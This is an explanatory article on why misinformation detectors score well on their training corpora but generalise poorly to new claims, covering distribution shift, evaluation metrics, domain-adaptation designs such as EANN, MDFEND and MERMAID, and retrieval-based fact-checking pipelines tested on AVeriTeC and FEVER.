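# How misinformation detectors handle claims and facts outside their training data

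## What a misinformation detector is and what it means for one to generalise

A misinformation detector is a system that classifies a claim or news article as misinformation or not. Most detectors are text classifiers. Developers train them on a corpus, a fixed collection of items that people have labelled as reliable or not, and then measure how often they label other items correctly. Detectors tend to score very well on unseen items from their training corpus, and much worse on claims, sources and events from outside it.

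Detectors' reported scores can be very high. In October 2026 Inderscience's *Research pick* (2026), a notice from a journal publisher, described a detector by Jonnala and Devi with an accuracy above 98% on two datasets. It combines a transformer encoder, a neural network that represents each word in the context of the words around it, with a search procedure that picks the network's settings. The notice gives no evidence that the detector would be right about 98 of every 100 stories published tomorrow. It omits which datasets the researchers used and how they divided them into training and test items, and it lists real social media content as the next thing to try.

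### How a classifier learns, and what a random split tests

A misinformation detector is trained on texts labelled "true" or "false". The program turns each text into numbers, either simple word counts or the richer representations of a transformer, and uses them to compute the probability that the text is false. A loss function measures how far that probability is from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights many thousands of times to reduce the loss. The model learns whatever patterns predict the labels, without looking up any facts. If a publisher's byline predicts the label, the model can learn to rely on it. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, meaning that it works within one corpus but has no stable link to truth.

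Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but developers start with a model such as BERT or DeBERTa, already pre-trained on a great deal of general text, and continue the training on labelled news. Because the model already has a working knowledge of English, it can learn more from a small corpus. In *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of detector on only 500 celebrity stories. Fine-tuned DeBERTa reached an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed fakes and false alarms), while a convolutional network without that pre-training reached 0.54.

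To test a detector, researchers hold some items back from training. When a corpus had no predefined split, Dell'Oglio and colleagues used 60% of it for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, with the same proportion of fake items in each part. This is standard good practice, and it catches a model that has merely memorised its training items. But a random split puts articles from the same outlets, months and events in both the training and test sets, and the same people labelled them all under the same rules. One write-up of a hoax can easily end up in the training set and another in the test set.

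A detector f assigns a label f(x) to an item x whose correct label is y. Testing on a random split estimates the probability that f(x) = y for items from the corpus, but a platform wants to know that probability for tomorrow's posts. The two probabilities match if tomorrow's posts follow the same distribution as the corpus, or if f happens to rely only on patterns that hold in both. Test items from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and items from a different source are out-of-distribution. A detector generalises to the extent that it stays accurate on out-of-distribution items. Dell'Oglio and colleagues write that the usual in-distribution testing gives "a false sense of security".

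### What the labels attach to

The meaning of a misinformation label can depend on whether experts judged a claim, an article or a publisher. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) sorts corpora by this unit. Claim labels come from fact-checking single statements. They are accurate but expensive, they omit the statement's context, and they usually exclude opinion and speculation, which can't be verified. Article labels cover a whole document, which may contain a dozen correct statements and one lie. Publisher labels rate an outlet on its record, and every article inherits that rating regardless of its content. Because there are far fewer publishers than claims, this is the cheapest way to label a large corpus, but also the noisiest.

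Four corpora recur throughout the research:

- LIAR, which Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, introduced, holds 12,836 short statements, mostly from 2007 to 2016, that editors at the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated on six levels from "pants on fire" to "true".
- ISOT holds 21,416 "real" articles, all of them from Reuters, and 22,828 "fake" ones from various unreliable websites, according to Cultural Cartography's *corpus isot fake news*.
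- FEVER holds 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, produced by altering sentences from Wikipedia, with the labels supported, refuted and not enough information.
- AVeriTeC holds 4,568 real claims from the files of 50 fact-checking organisations, to which Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, attached evidence from the web.

Every real article in ISOT comes from Reuters, so the dataset's real and fake labels in effect record whether Reuters published the article. A detector can therefore label every article correctly just by recognising Reuters copy.

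A detector's score depends at least as much on the corpus as on the model. In the tests by Dell'Oglio and colleagues, the same DeBERTa model, fine-tuned separately on each corpus, scored an F1 of 1.0 on ISOT and 0.63 on LIAR-PLUS, an extended version of LIAR. Logistic regression on word counts, a method decades older than the transformer, scored 0.99 on ISOT. A score of 98% may therefore reflect an easy corpus rather than a powerful detector. Scores from different corpora also can't show which detector is better. In November 2026, *Indore IIM Researchers Develop AI Model To Detect Fake News* (Gautam, 2026) reported a detector with 79% accuracy on the 72,095 items of the WELFake corpus, and that detector could be better or worse than the one that scored 98%.

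### Three ways the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. The shift can be in the texts themselves, the share of them that is false, or the correct answer for a given text. Each kind of shift harms the detector's performance in a different way and needs a different fix.

When the texts change, P(x) changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. An example is a detector trained on articles about the 2016 American election and then applied to articles about the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame. The rule linking text to truth may be unchanged, but the detector learned only an approximation of that rule, fitted to its training examples, and it has to extrapolate where it had none. News makes this shift more or less permanent because people value news for its novelty, as Verhoeven and colleagues point out, and novel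 stories involve people, events or combinations of the two that no earlier corpus contains.

The share of false items, P(y), can change even if false items look the same as before. AVeriTeC is split by date, and the share of refuted claims rises from 56.8% in the training set to 61.0% in the development set and 62.0% in the test set. Schlichtkrull and colleagues explain that journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to check, so these figures reflect what fact-checkers work on and don't show how much of what people post is false.

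A change in P(y) does the most harm where false items are rare. If a detector correctly classifies 98% of false items and 98% of true ones, then 98% of its alarms are correct on a corpus that is half false. On a platform where 1% of posts are false, 10,000 posts include 100 false ones, of which the detector catches 98. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 true posts, which is 198. About two in three alarms are now wrong, although the detector distinguishes true posts from false ones as well as before. An operator who knows the new share of false posts can compensate by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the detector will then miss more false posts.

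The hardest change is in P(y|x), the probability of a label given the text. If a minister resigns on Tuesday morning, the sentence "the minister has resigned" is false on Monday and true on Tuesday. A detector that reads only the text must give the sentence the same label on both days, so it is wrong on one of them. More training examples of the same sort will not help.

Adding context partly helps. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example "unemployment is rising", which is neither true nor false until someone specifies a country and a period. Their annotators therefore rewrote claims to include the missing context and recorded each claim's date, speaker and location. With a date attached, Monday's sentence and Tuesday's are different inputs and no longer contradict each other, but the detector still has to find out what happened on Tuesday.

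P(y|x) can also change between corpora when no fact has changed, because the labelling rules differ. Some of the corpora in Dell'Oglio and colleagues' comparison count satire as real news, while others reserve "real" for factual reporting. The team reduced PolitiFact's six levels to two by counting "barely true" as fake and "half true" as real, but another team could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. A detector trained under one set of rules and tested under another will lose points for applying the rules it learned.

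In practice, a new corpus usually brings new topics, a new share of false items and new labelling rules at the same time. Dell'Oglio and colleagues therefore treat their results as measuring the combined effect of these shifts, and do not attribute the drop in performance to any one of them.

### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, on real and fake items alike, that are correct. Inderscience describes the 98% figure as missing one or two fake items in every 100, but accuracy also counts real items wrongly labelled fake, and it is measured over all items rather than only the fakes. If a test set has 1,000 articles of which 100 are fake, a detector that misses 20 of the fakes and makes no other mistake has 98% accuracy, even though it misses a fifth of the fakes.

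Precision and recall separate the kinds of mistake a detector makes. For the class "false", precision is the share of the detector's "false" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of false items that it labels "false". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

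The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells of the table of outcomes. With "false" as the class to detect, let TP be the false items caught, FN the false items missed, TN the true items cleared and FP the true items wrongly flagged. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance-level prediction, and it depends less on class balance than F1 does.

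If 68 of 100 claims are false, a detector that answers "false" every time has an accuracy of 68%. For the class "false", its precision is 0.68 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.81. It never answers "true", so its F1 for that class is 0, and the macro-F1 is about 0.40. TN and FN are both zero, so the MCC formula gives zero over zero, and the MCC is set to 0 by convention. A second detector might correctly label 44 of the 68 false claims and 24 of the 32 true ones, which also gives an accuracy of 68%.

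| Detector | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "false" every time | 68% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Catches 44 of 68 false claims, clears 24 of 32 true ones | 68% | 0.67 | 0.37 |

These two can have the same accuracy, though only the second has learned anything. A score therefore also needs a baseline. On LIAR's six levels, always giving the most common label yields an accuracy of 0.208, and Wang's best model, which used the speaker's details as well as the text, reached 0.274. That is far below 98%, but the baseline lets a reader see that the model added 6.6 percentage points.

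### Two kinds of missing knowledge

"Knowledge outside the training set" can mean facts absent from the labelled corpus, or facts later than a language model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The difference matters when the detector is a large language model.

ISOT's articles date from 2016 and 2017, so a detector fine-tuned on ISOT has had no labelled example about the Notre-Dame fire. A language model with a 2024 cutoff was probably pre-trained on thousands of pages about it. The facts a model holds in its weights are its parametric knowledge, and someone can prompt such a model with a claim about the fire without any labelled corpus. A minister's resignation last Tuesday is in neither the corpus nor the weights, so a person or a search tool has to supply it.

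The cutoff also changes what a test measures. AVeriTeC's test claims run from the end of October 2020 to December 2021. Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that if a model's training text stops before the test period begins, pre-training cannot have leaked anything about the answers. A model with a later cutoff may have been trained on the published fact-checks, so even if the claims are absent from its labelled training data, a good score could come from either reasoning or recall. Dell'Oglio and colleagues give the same warning about their own results for language models, since they could not control for what was in the models' pre-training data.

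Researchers disagree about what a detector needs in order to generalise. Some hold that misinformation is worded in similar ways across topics and sources, and that the right training can separate these patterns from the quirks of a particular corpus. Others think a detector must retrieve and read outside documents before it can judge a new claim. A more recent view is that large language models have learned enough about the world, and reason well enough, to judge most claims without outside evidence. Sceptics argue that what counts as misinformation depends too much on context and contested definitions for any general detector to settle, and that people must make the judgement, with software at most assisting them.

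## The view that wording carries a signal that transfers

The case for detectors that read only the text starts from the motives of the people who write misinformation. They want money or political advantage, so their stories are often opinionated and inflammatory, as Nan, Cao and colleagues argued in *MDFEND* (2021). *On Unifying Misinformation Detection* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended the point to clickbait and false rumours. A long article and a one-line headline look different, but the writers of both want to deceive, and a sensational style helps them do it on any topic. Sourcing may differ too, because a reporter can name the witness or document behind a story, while someone who made it up has to stay vague or invent a source. If these habits are the same in a pandemic as in an election, a detector that learned them from old stories can recognise them in new ones.

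Text is also the only thing a detector is sure to have. Wang, Ma and colleagues pointed out in *EANN* (2018) that checked posts about a new event are hard to get in time. In the first hours after an earthquake, there may be no article or fact-check to retrieve either. A detector that judges wording can still give a verdict within seconds of the post.

Supporters of this view accept that classifiers learn shortcuts, but attribute this to how they are trained. They argue that training on data from enough domains, or with a procedure that penalises patterns specific to one domain, should make a classifier rely on patterns that hold across domains. A domain is a body of text with its own topics, outlets and labelling rules, such as health news or a single corpus. However, style is not necessarily stable across domains. *Memory-Guided Multi-View Multi-Domain Fake News Detection* (2022) lists emotions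 and styles, along with words, among the things that differ between news domains.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from its training domain to a new one. For a classifier h,

E_new(h) ≤ E_train(h) + ½d + λ.

E_train and E_new are the classifier's error rates in the two domains. The divergence d measures how much the texts in the two domains differ in ways that classifiers of the type in use can detect. Any two such classifiers disagree at some rate in each domain, and d is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. λ is the combined error of the best joint classifier, the one whose error rates in the two domains have the lowest sum. Estimating d from samples adds a further term to the bound, which shrinks as the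 samples grow.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier. If h is wrong about a new item, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree. So E_new(h) is at most h*'s error in the new domain plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. That rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate in the training domain. They can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate in the training domain is at most the sum of their errors there. Adding these terms gives the bound.

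Suppose a detector has an error rate of 2% in its training domain, d is 0.2 and λ is 0.05. Its error in the new domain is then at most 17%. If λ is 0.6 instead, the upper bound rises to 72%, which is too high to be useful, although the actual error could be lower.

Estimating the divergence d doesn't require labels. Ben-David and colleagues mix unlabelled texts from both domains and train a classifier to tell which domain each text came from. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the divergence. This method requires a sample from the new domain, which doesn't exist yet when the domain is future events. Most of the designs below therefore reduce the differences among existing domains, in the hope that the next one will resemble them. Estimating λ is harder still because it requires labels from the new domain.

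Most of these designs date from 2018 to 2022, and their scores are outdated, but the ideas are still in use. Dell'Oglio and colleagues sort the designs built for generalisation into two families, those that look for features common to all domains and those that combine several specialist models.

### Removing the event from the features

EANN, the Event Adversarial Neural Network, belongs to the first family and is designed to reduce d. A feature extractor turns a post's text and image into a list of numbers. A detector uses that list to compute the probability that the post is fake, and an event discriminator uses it to predict which event the post is about. If the discriminator predicts correctly, the features still contain information specific to the event, such as the name of a hurricane.

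The overall loss is

L_final = L_d − w·L_e,

where L_d is the detector's loss, L_e is the discriminator's loss and w is a weight that Wang and colleagues set to 1. Training adjusts the discriminator to lower L_e. It adjusts the extractor to lower L_d and, at the same time, to raise L_e. This takes one extra layer between the extractor and the discriminator, which passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −w on the way back. If all goes well, the discriminator ends up guessing while the detector still works.

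Wang and colleagues kept the events in their training and test sets separate, so they tested detection on new events. For models that used both text and images, adding the discriminator raised accuracy from 64.8% to 71.5% on Twitter posts and from 79.5% to 82.7% on posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. A text-only model without the discriminator reached only 53.2% on the Twitter data, where over 70% of the posts concerned a single event.

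Separating the events does not fix one weakness in the Weibo result. The real posts came from authoritative outlets such as the news agency Xinhua, and the fake ones from Weibo's rumour-debunking system. Any difference in style between Xinhua and ordinary users is present in every event, so training against the discriminator does not push the extractor to discard it.

Removing information can also raise λ. An extractor that threw everything away would leave the discriminator helpless, and the detector too.

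Researchers are still looking for transferable features. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a hierarchical method for transferring knowledge between domains in *A Macro- and Micro-Hierarchical Transfer Learning Framework for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection*. *Consistent and Invariant Generalization Learning for Short-video Misinformation Detection* (2025) deals with video. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, to remove domain-specific traces from features that describe a clip's emotion, meaning, images and timing.

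### Experts and a gate

A health hoax and a financial hoax may have different giveaways. A mixture of experts allows for this by training several small networks and a gate that sets how much weight each one gets. This can lower λ in the bound, because a classifier that treats health and finance differently may do well on both when a single rule would not.

In Nan and colleagues' MDFEND, the pre-trained model BERT first turns the words into vectors. Each expert i, a small convolutional network, computes its own summary r_i of the post. The gate reads a vector s for the whole text and a learned vector m for its domain, and produces weights a_i that add up to 1. The final representation is

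v = a_1·r_1 + a_2·r_2 + … + a_T·r_T,

and a classifier reads v to decide whether the post is fake.

Nan and colleagues tested MDFEND on Weibo21, their corpus of 9,128 Weibo posts in nine domains. It reached an F1 of 0.914, against 0.898 for a text-only EANN and 0.880 for a classifier on top of frozen BERT. All nine domains were in the training data, so this result is weak evidence of how well MDFEND would handle a new one. A post's domain also helps predict its label, since 76% of the posts about disasters are fake but only 27% of those about finance. Simply pooling the nine domains for training had mixed effects. It raised one convolutional network's F1 from 0.778 to 0.884 on military news but lowered it from 0.905 to 0.877 on health.

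MDFEND needs someone to supply each post's domain, and a post about a new subject may not have one. In *FuDFEND*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced the single label with a network that infers how much a post belongs to each domain, so a post can be partly about health and partly about politics. They reported better transfer to a corpus without domain labels.

Liguori, Pisani and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking domain barriers*, went further with MERMAID, whose gate reads only the text. They build it in five steps:

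1. Train one expert on each known corpus, on top of a frozen DeBERTa language model.
2. Adapt every expert to each of the other corpora, using 300 items set aside from each.
3. Merge all the versions adapted to a given corpus into one expert for that corpus.
4. Freeze the merged experts.
5. Train the gate to weight their verdicts, with the side task of recognising which corpus an item came from.

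They then trained MERMAID on four of five corpora and tested it on the one left out, repeating this until they had tested it on each corpus. A detector that guesses has a mean recall, the average of its recall on real and on fake items, of 0.5.

| Corpus left out | EANN, macro-F1 | MERMAID, macro-F1 | MERMAID, mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop (celebrity news) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| PolitiFact | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
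| MD | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| CoAID (Covid-19) | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| LIAR | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

MERMAID had the best macro-F1 of the five methods on every corpus, but on GossipCop and LIAR it was barely better than guessing. EANN's mean recall on PolitiFact was 0.37. Reversing all its verdicts would have given a mean recall of 0.63, higher than MERMAID's. Patterns associated with fakes in the other four corpora were apparently associated with real items in PolitiFact, which is when λ is large.

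The gate is also fragile. Without its preliminary training, MERMAID's macro-F1 on PolitiFact dropped from 0.58 to 0.34. On CoAID, the gate sent everything to one expert and left the others unused. In an independent test, Dell'Oglio and colleagues found that MERMAID was effective on corpora left out of its training but needed a lot of data.

A more recent mixture, in Lu and Li's *From Blind Transfer to Wise Selection* (2026), draws only on the domains most relevant to the target domain, which improved F1 on Weibo21 by 1.5%. *MOMENTA* (2026) applies a mixture of experts to multimodal posts and adds a component that tracks change over time.

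### Names that change sides

A detector can also fail within a single domain as time passes. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, found that 97% of the Weibo items naming Donald Trump from 2010 to 2017 were real, compared with 33% in 2018. For Lionel Messi, the share fell from 100% to 11%. The early counts are small, 29 items for Trump and 8 for Messi, but a classifier can still learn from them to treat either name as a sign that an item is real.

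Their remedy is to train a second model that sees only the names. The main detector reads the whole text and gives a raw score r_text, the second model gives r_names, and during training the probability that the item is fake is

p = σ(0.8·r_text + 0.2·r_names),

where σ converts a score into a probability. The loss penalises errors in p and, with a weight of 0.2, errors of the names-only model by itself. Suppose a real training item mentions Trump. The names-only model already pushes p towards "real", so there is less pressure on the main detector to learn the same association. When training is over, Zhu and colleagues throw the second model away and use σ(r_text). In terms of the bound, they are trying to remove a feature whose link to the label differs between past and future.

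They applied this to five detectors, training on items up to 2017 and testing on items from 2018. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over ten runs.

| Detector | Weibo, alone | Weibo, with names model | GossipCop, alone | GossipCop, with names model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU (recurrent network) | 0.717 | 0.732 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| EANN, text only | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.793 | 0.794 |
| BERT | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.787 | 0.797 |
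| MDFEND | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| BERT with emotion features | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.801 |

The gains are consistent but small. They are larger on Weibo, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to length, since a name makes up more of the text in a shorter item. Weibo items average 120 words or characters, compared with 606 for GossipCop.

On Weibo, plain BERT did better than both EANN and MDFEND, the two designs meant to generalise. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because Zhu and colleagues used the year of publication in place of real event and domain labels. Still, neither design provided robustness that carried over to a different kind of shift.

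Zhu and colleagues also ran the detectors on ten months of data from a live system in 2021. The names model improved macro-F1 by 0.6% to 2.6% in relative terms. For business reasons, they could not publish the absolute scores.

### Training on several kinds of misinformation

Lee and colleagues trained their model, UnifiedM2, on four tasks: detecting political bias in sentences, fake news in articles, false rumours in tweets and clickbait in headlines. The tasks share one encoder, based on the language model RoBERTa, and each has its own small classifier. Training minimises the sum of the four losses, with extra copies of items from the smaller corpora. A pattern that works in only one corpus lowers only one of the losses, so the encoder should come to rely on patterns that several tasks share. A broader mix of training data also makes it more likely that a new domain resembles part of it,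 which would lower d.

Lee and colleagues tested it on new events using a corpus of rumours about nine events. They trained the shared encoder without any rumours, fine-tuned it on eight of the events and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each event. Average accuracy was 64.7%, 16.4 percentage points above one earlier system and 25.1 above another.

Those gains look less impressive beside a baseline. In the two-label version of the corpus that Lee and colleagues describe, 1,067 of 1,705 tweets have the same label, so a detector that always chose that label would be right 63% of the time over the whole corpus. The balance varies by event, so the baseline for the nine-event average may differ. UnifiedM2 also had a lower macro-F1 than the system it beat by 25.1 points on accuracy, 44.7% compared with 46.6%. It still seems to have learned something, because RoBERTa without the extra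 tasks scored only 33.9%.

Their tests on new corpora provide better evidence. With 50 labelled examples for each of five tasks, UnifiedM2 averaged a macro-F1 of 70.3%, compared with 65.2% for encoders trained on one task and 41.8% for unmodified RoBERTa.

More data did not always help. Adding fake news articles to the rumour task cut F1 on rumours from 86.9% to 78.7%, perhaps because long articles have little in common with tweets. Adding the same articles to a mix of rumours, bias and clickbait raised F1 on rumours from 90.5% to 92.5%. So the claim that all misinformation shares a style is only partly true, and how much a detector gains from a shared style depends on which types of data are combined.

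### Abstaining on unfamiliar items

Suprem and Pu (2022), in *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, accept that a detector will fail on much new material and try to identify what it can handle. They fine-tuned each detector on one of nine Covid-19 corpora and tested it on the others. Detectors were more accurate when the new corpus overlapped more with the training data in their internal representations.

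Their method, KMeans-Proxy, groups the training items into several clusters per label and stores the centre of each cluster. For a new item, the detector finds the nearest centre and abstains if that centre's label differs from its prediction, or if the item lies more than one standard deviation from the centre. This leaves the detector unchanged and in effect limits its predictions to the part of the new domain where d is small.

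For a detector trained on CoAID, F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.94 on one corpus of Covid-19 articles and from 0.55 to 0.68 on a corpus of social media rumours, but fell from 0.58 to 0.55 on another set of articles. A detector that abstains can raise its F1 by judging fewer items, so the score means little without the share of items it declines. It may also decline the most novel claims, which are often the ones a platform most needs to have checked.

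### When the same words change from false to true

Ben-David and colleagues' main example is a spam filter applied to a new user, which should work as long as people broadly agree on what spam is. They also mention sentiment, which is fairly stable across kinds of text because it depends on general properties of language. A simpler version of their bound includes a term for the difference between the two domains' labelling rules, which they "expect to be small".

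It is reasonable to expect wording to carry a signal that transfers for spam and film reviews, but not for a sentence like "the minister has resigned", which can be false one day and true the next.

Suppose people post exactly the same mix of texts on Monday and Tuesday, but 30% of the posts are sentences whose truth changed overnight. The divergence d in the bound is zero, so an event discriminator would find nothing to remove. Yet any detector that reads only the text, however it was trained, is wrong about each of those sentences on one of the two days, so a detector that was perfect on Monday is wrong about 30% of Tuesday's posts. Any such detector's error rates for the two days add up to at least 30%, so λ is at least 0.3.

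In practice, few posts repeat an old falsehood word for word after it has come true. However, Suprem and Pu found true and fake items from different corpora in the same regions of BERT's representation. This overlap could reflect different labelling rules, or a representation too coarse to separate the items, so it is weaker evidence than the argument about identical sentences.

Defenders of text-only detection can reply that the detector estimates whether the writer means to deceive, or whether the source is generally reliable, rather than whether the claim is true. Wang and colleagues define fake news as news that is "intentionally fabricated" and can be verified as false, and the argument from motive is about the first half of that definition. Someone who invents the minister's resignation on Monday may write differently from the reporter who confirms it on Tuesday, even if both posts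 contain the same sentence.

This is a reasonable defence, but it changes what a verdict means. A person who passes on a false rumour in good faith may write just as someone telling the truth does, and the detector will let the post through. It will also flag a true story told in lurid prose. A careful fabricator can copy the sober style of a news agency. The defence also fits ratings of publishers, such as those in Verhoeven and colleagues' misinfo-general corpus, much better than LIAR's ratings of single statements, where a politician's accurate and inaccurate claims may sound alike.

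An estimate of intent could still help decide which posts people should check first, though they might have to check many real ones too. Zhu and colleagues' live data contained 774 fake items and 30,977 real ones. Their main measure for such skewed data considers only thresholds at which a detector flags at most 10% of real items. At that limit, a detector would flag about 3,100 real items, so even if it caught every fake, only about one in five flagged items would be fake.

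## The view that a verdict needs evidence from outside the model

On this view, the truth of a claim depends on the world and not on its wording, so a detector has to retrieve documents from the web, an archive or a knowledge base and compare the claim with them before it gives a verdict.

A detector with retrieval computes f(x, E) instead of f(x), where E is the evidence it has found. In the example of the minister's resignation, the minister is still giving interviews as minister on Monday, and newspapers print a resignation letter on Tuesday. Because E differs between the two days, the detector can correctly give the same sentence a different verdict each day without any change to f.

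Retrieval also changes what the detector has to learn. It needs to recognise when a passage supports or contradicts a claim, and this is much the same task whether the claim is about a vaccine or a football transfer. If the skill carries over, the detector can judge a claim unlike any in its training data. Its operator can give it new facts by updating the source, without retraining the detector.

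All this depends on someone having published the relevant facts, on the detector finding them, and on it drawing the right conclusion from them.

### One claim through the pipeline

On 2 November 2020, the American politician Morgan Griffith claimed, "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years." Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this claim and the evidence annotators found for it as their example in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*.

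A checker first has to pick the claim out of everything else the politician said. A classifier can learn to do this from sentences that people have marked as checkable or not. AVeriTeC's annotators did it by hand, taking the central claim from a fact-checking article and discarding speculation, so systems tested on AVeriTeC start from cleaner input than a platform would give them. Even after the annotators rewrote Griffith's claim, it is unclear which years it covers.

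The next step is to write questions whose answers would settle the claim. The annotators asked when US emissions dropped, whether they rose after 2017, and what the total was in 2007. A system usually prompts a language model to write such questions, often with questions from similar training claims as examples. The main danger is choosing the wrong questions. A system that looks up emissions only for 2007 and 2017 will find a fall and miss the rise that followed.

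The choice of questions strongly affects what a search finds. In a check of 20 claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues searched Google with the claim and a model's questions and found useful evidence for 9, compared with 16 when they used the annotators' questions. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for only 6 of the same 20.

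The search itself can match words or meanings. BM25, a standard word-matching formula, gives more weight to rare words and needs no training. Dense retrieval uses a trained encoder to turn the query and each passage into vectors, then picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. It can match "emissions fell" with "the country released less carbon dioxide", which BM25 may miss. A hybrid search merges the two rankings, for example by giving each passage a score of

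1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are its positions in the two lists, counted from zero. A passage in tenth place on both lists scores 0.029 and beats one that tops a single list and is missing from the other, which scores 0.017. No ranking helps if the text is missing, however. A team in the 2024 AVeriTeC competition found that for 297 of 500 claims, the software that extracted text from web pages had failed on at least one page the annotators had used.

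A second trained model, called a reranker, then processes the claim and each candidate passage together and scores the passage's relevance. The system keeps only the few with the highest scores. It may keep three pages about the fall up to 2017 and drop the one about 2018.

The system now has to judge whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. AVeriTeC's original baseline used a version of BERT, fine-tuned on the training claims, to label each question-answer pair separately as supporting, refuting or irrelevant. This works badly for Griffith's claim. The first answer, that emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007, supports nothing without the 2017 figure of 6,472 million tonnes, which is 12% lower. Most recent systems therefore give a language model all the evidence at once.

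The baseline combined the judgements using a fixed rule. It labelled a claim "supported" if there was only supporting evidence, "refuted" if there was only refuting evidence, "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking" if there was both, and "not enough evidence" if there was neither. Even with the annotators' own evidence, only 10% of its "conflicting" verdicts were correct, often because the classifier had mistaken harmless context for a refutation.

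The annotators labelled Griffith's claim "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking" because one source estimated that emissions rose by 3.4% in 2018. That label is debatable, since a 3.4% rise from the 2017 total would still leave emissions about 9% below 2007. The 9% figure is rough because the 2018 estimate covers only carbon dioxide. A system that found all these facts and answered "supported" would get no credit.

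### Finding evidence and using it

Developers can't tell from a pipeline's overall accuracy which step went wrong. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by following the annotated evidence for 293 claims through a pipeline built on a 9-billion-parameter language model. The claims came from AVeriTeC, FEVER and FEVER 2.0, a later set that people wrote to be hard for detectors.

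The first searches covered tiny stores that held little except the annotators' evidence. A single search gave the language model complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. Accuracy was still only 81% on FEVER, 74% on FEVER 2.0 and 65% on AVeriTeC, where always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%.

Many of these errors were needless abstentions. The pipeline returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and in 33 of those cases the model had the complete evidence. The model itself abstained in 15 of the 33, and automatic checks overturned its verdict in the other 18. One FEVER claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that contradicts this and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The checks found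 no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

Pavlíček and colleagues then ran the same claims against the full collections, with 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and tens of thousands of archived web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model plan further searches did not make up the loss. The team had used these claims while developing the system, and the sample, about 100 claims per corpus, was too small to rule out a small benefit from extra searching.

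Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, measured the same gap in the other direction by replacing retrieved passages with the annotators' evidence. This raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 points across four corpora, and they conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. The results of Pavlíček and colleagues complicate this conclusion, because on Wikipedia the loss from using the full collection came from claims labelled "not enough information", which had no annotated evidence to miss. A larger collection may lead the model to give a verdict simply because it contains more passages that look relevant.

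### Where the evidence comes from

Early work, such as FEVER, used a fixed snapshot of 5.4 million Wikipedia pages as evidence. A detector built for FEVER can check a new claim about an old subject, such as who directed a film, even if no training claim mentioned the film. It can't check anything that happened after the snapshot or anything too minor for an encyclopedia. A live copy of Wikipedia would ease the first problem to the extent that volunteers keep it current. FEVER's claims are also easier to look up than most rumours, because each began as a sentence in Wikipedia.

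AVeriTeC's organisers later provided stores of web pages. In 2024 each claim had its own store, averaging 955 documents from Google searches restricted to dates before the claim. The stores cover politics, health and local events that an encyclopedia may omit. They are a good way to compare systems, and teams can use them to test many retrieval methods without paying for searches. However, the organisers used the annotators' questions and answers to help write the search queries, and added the pages the annotators had used. New claims don't come with these answers, and a system can't use a store to check a claim until someone has built one for it.

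A language model agent with live web search can find evidence on any claim discussed on a page its search engine has indexed. It can also adjust its searches when an early result raises a new question. FIRE, one such design, chooses at each step between giving a verdict and searching again. The agent can't read pages behind a login, and it finds little about an event that only a few witnesses know of so far. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a finding by FIRE's developers that forcing more searches raised the cost without improving accuracy. Usmanova and colleagues found that a FIRE-style agent did better than a single search on AVeriTeC, but still far worse than a model given the annotators' evidence.

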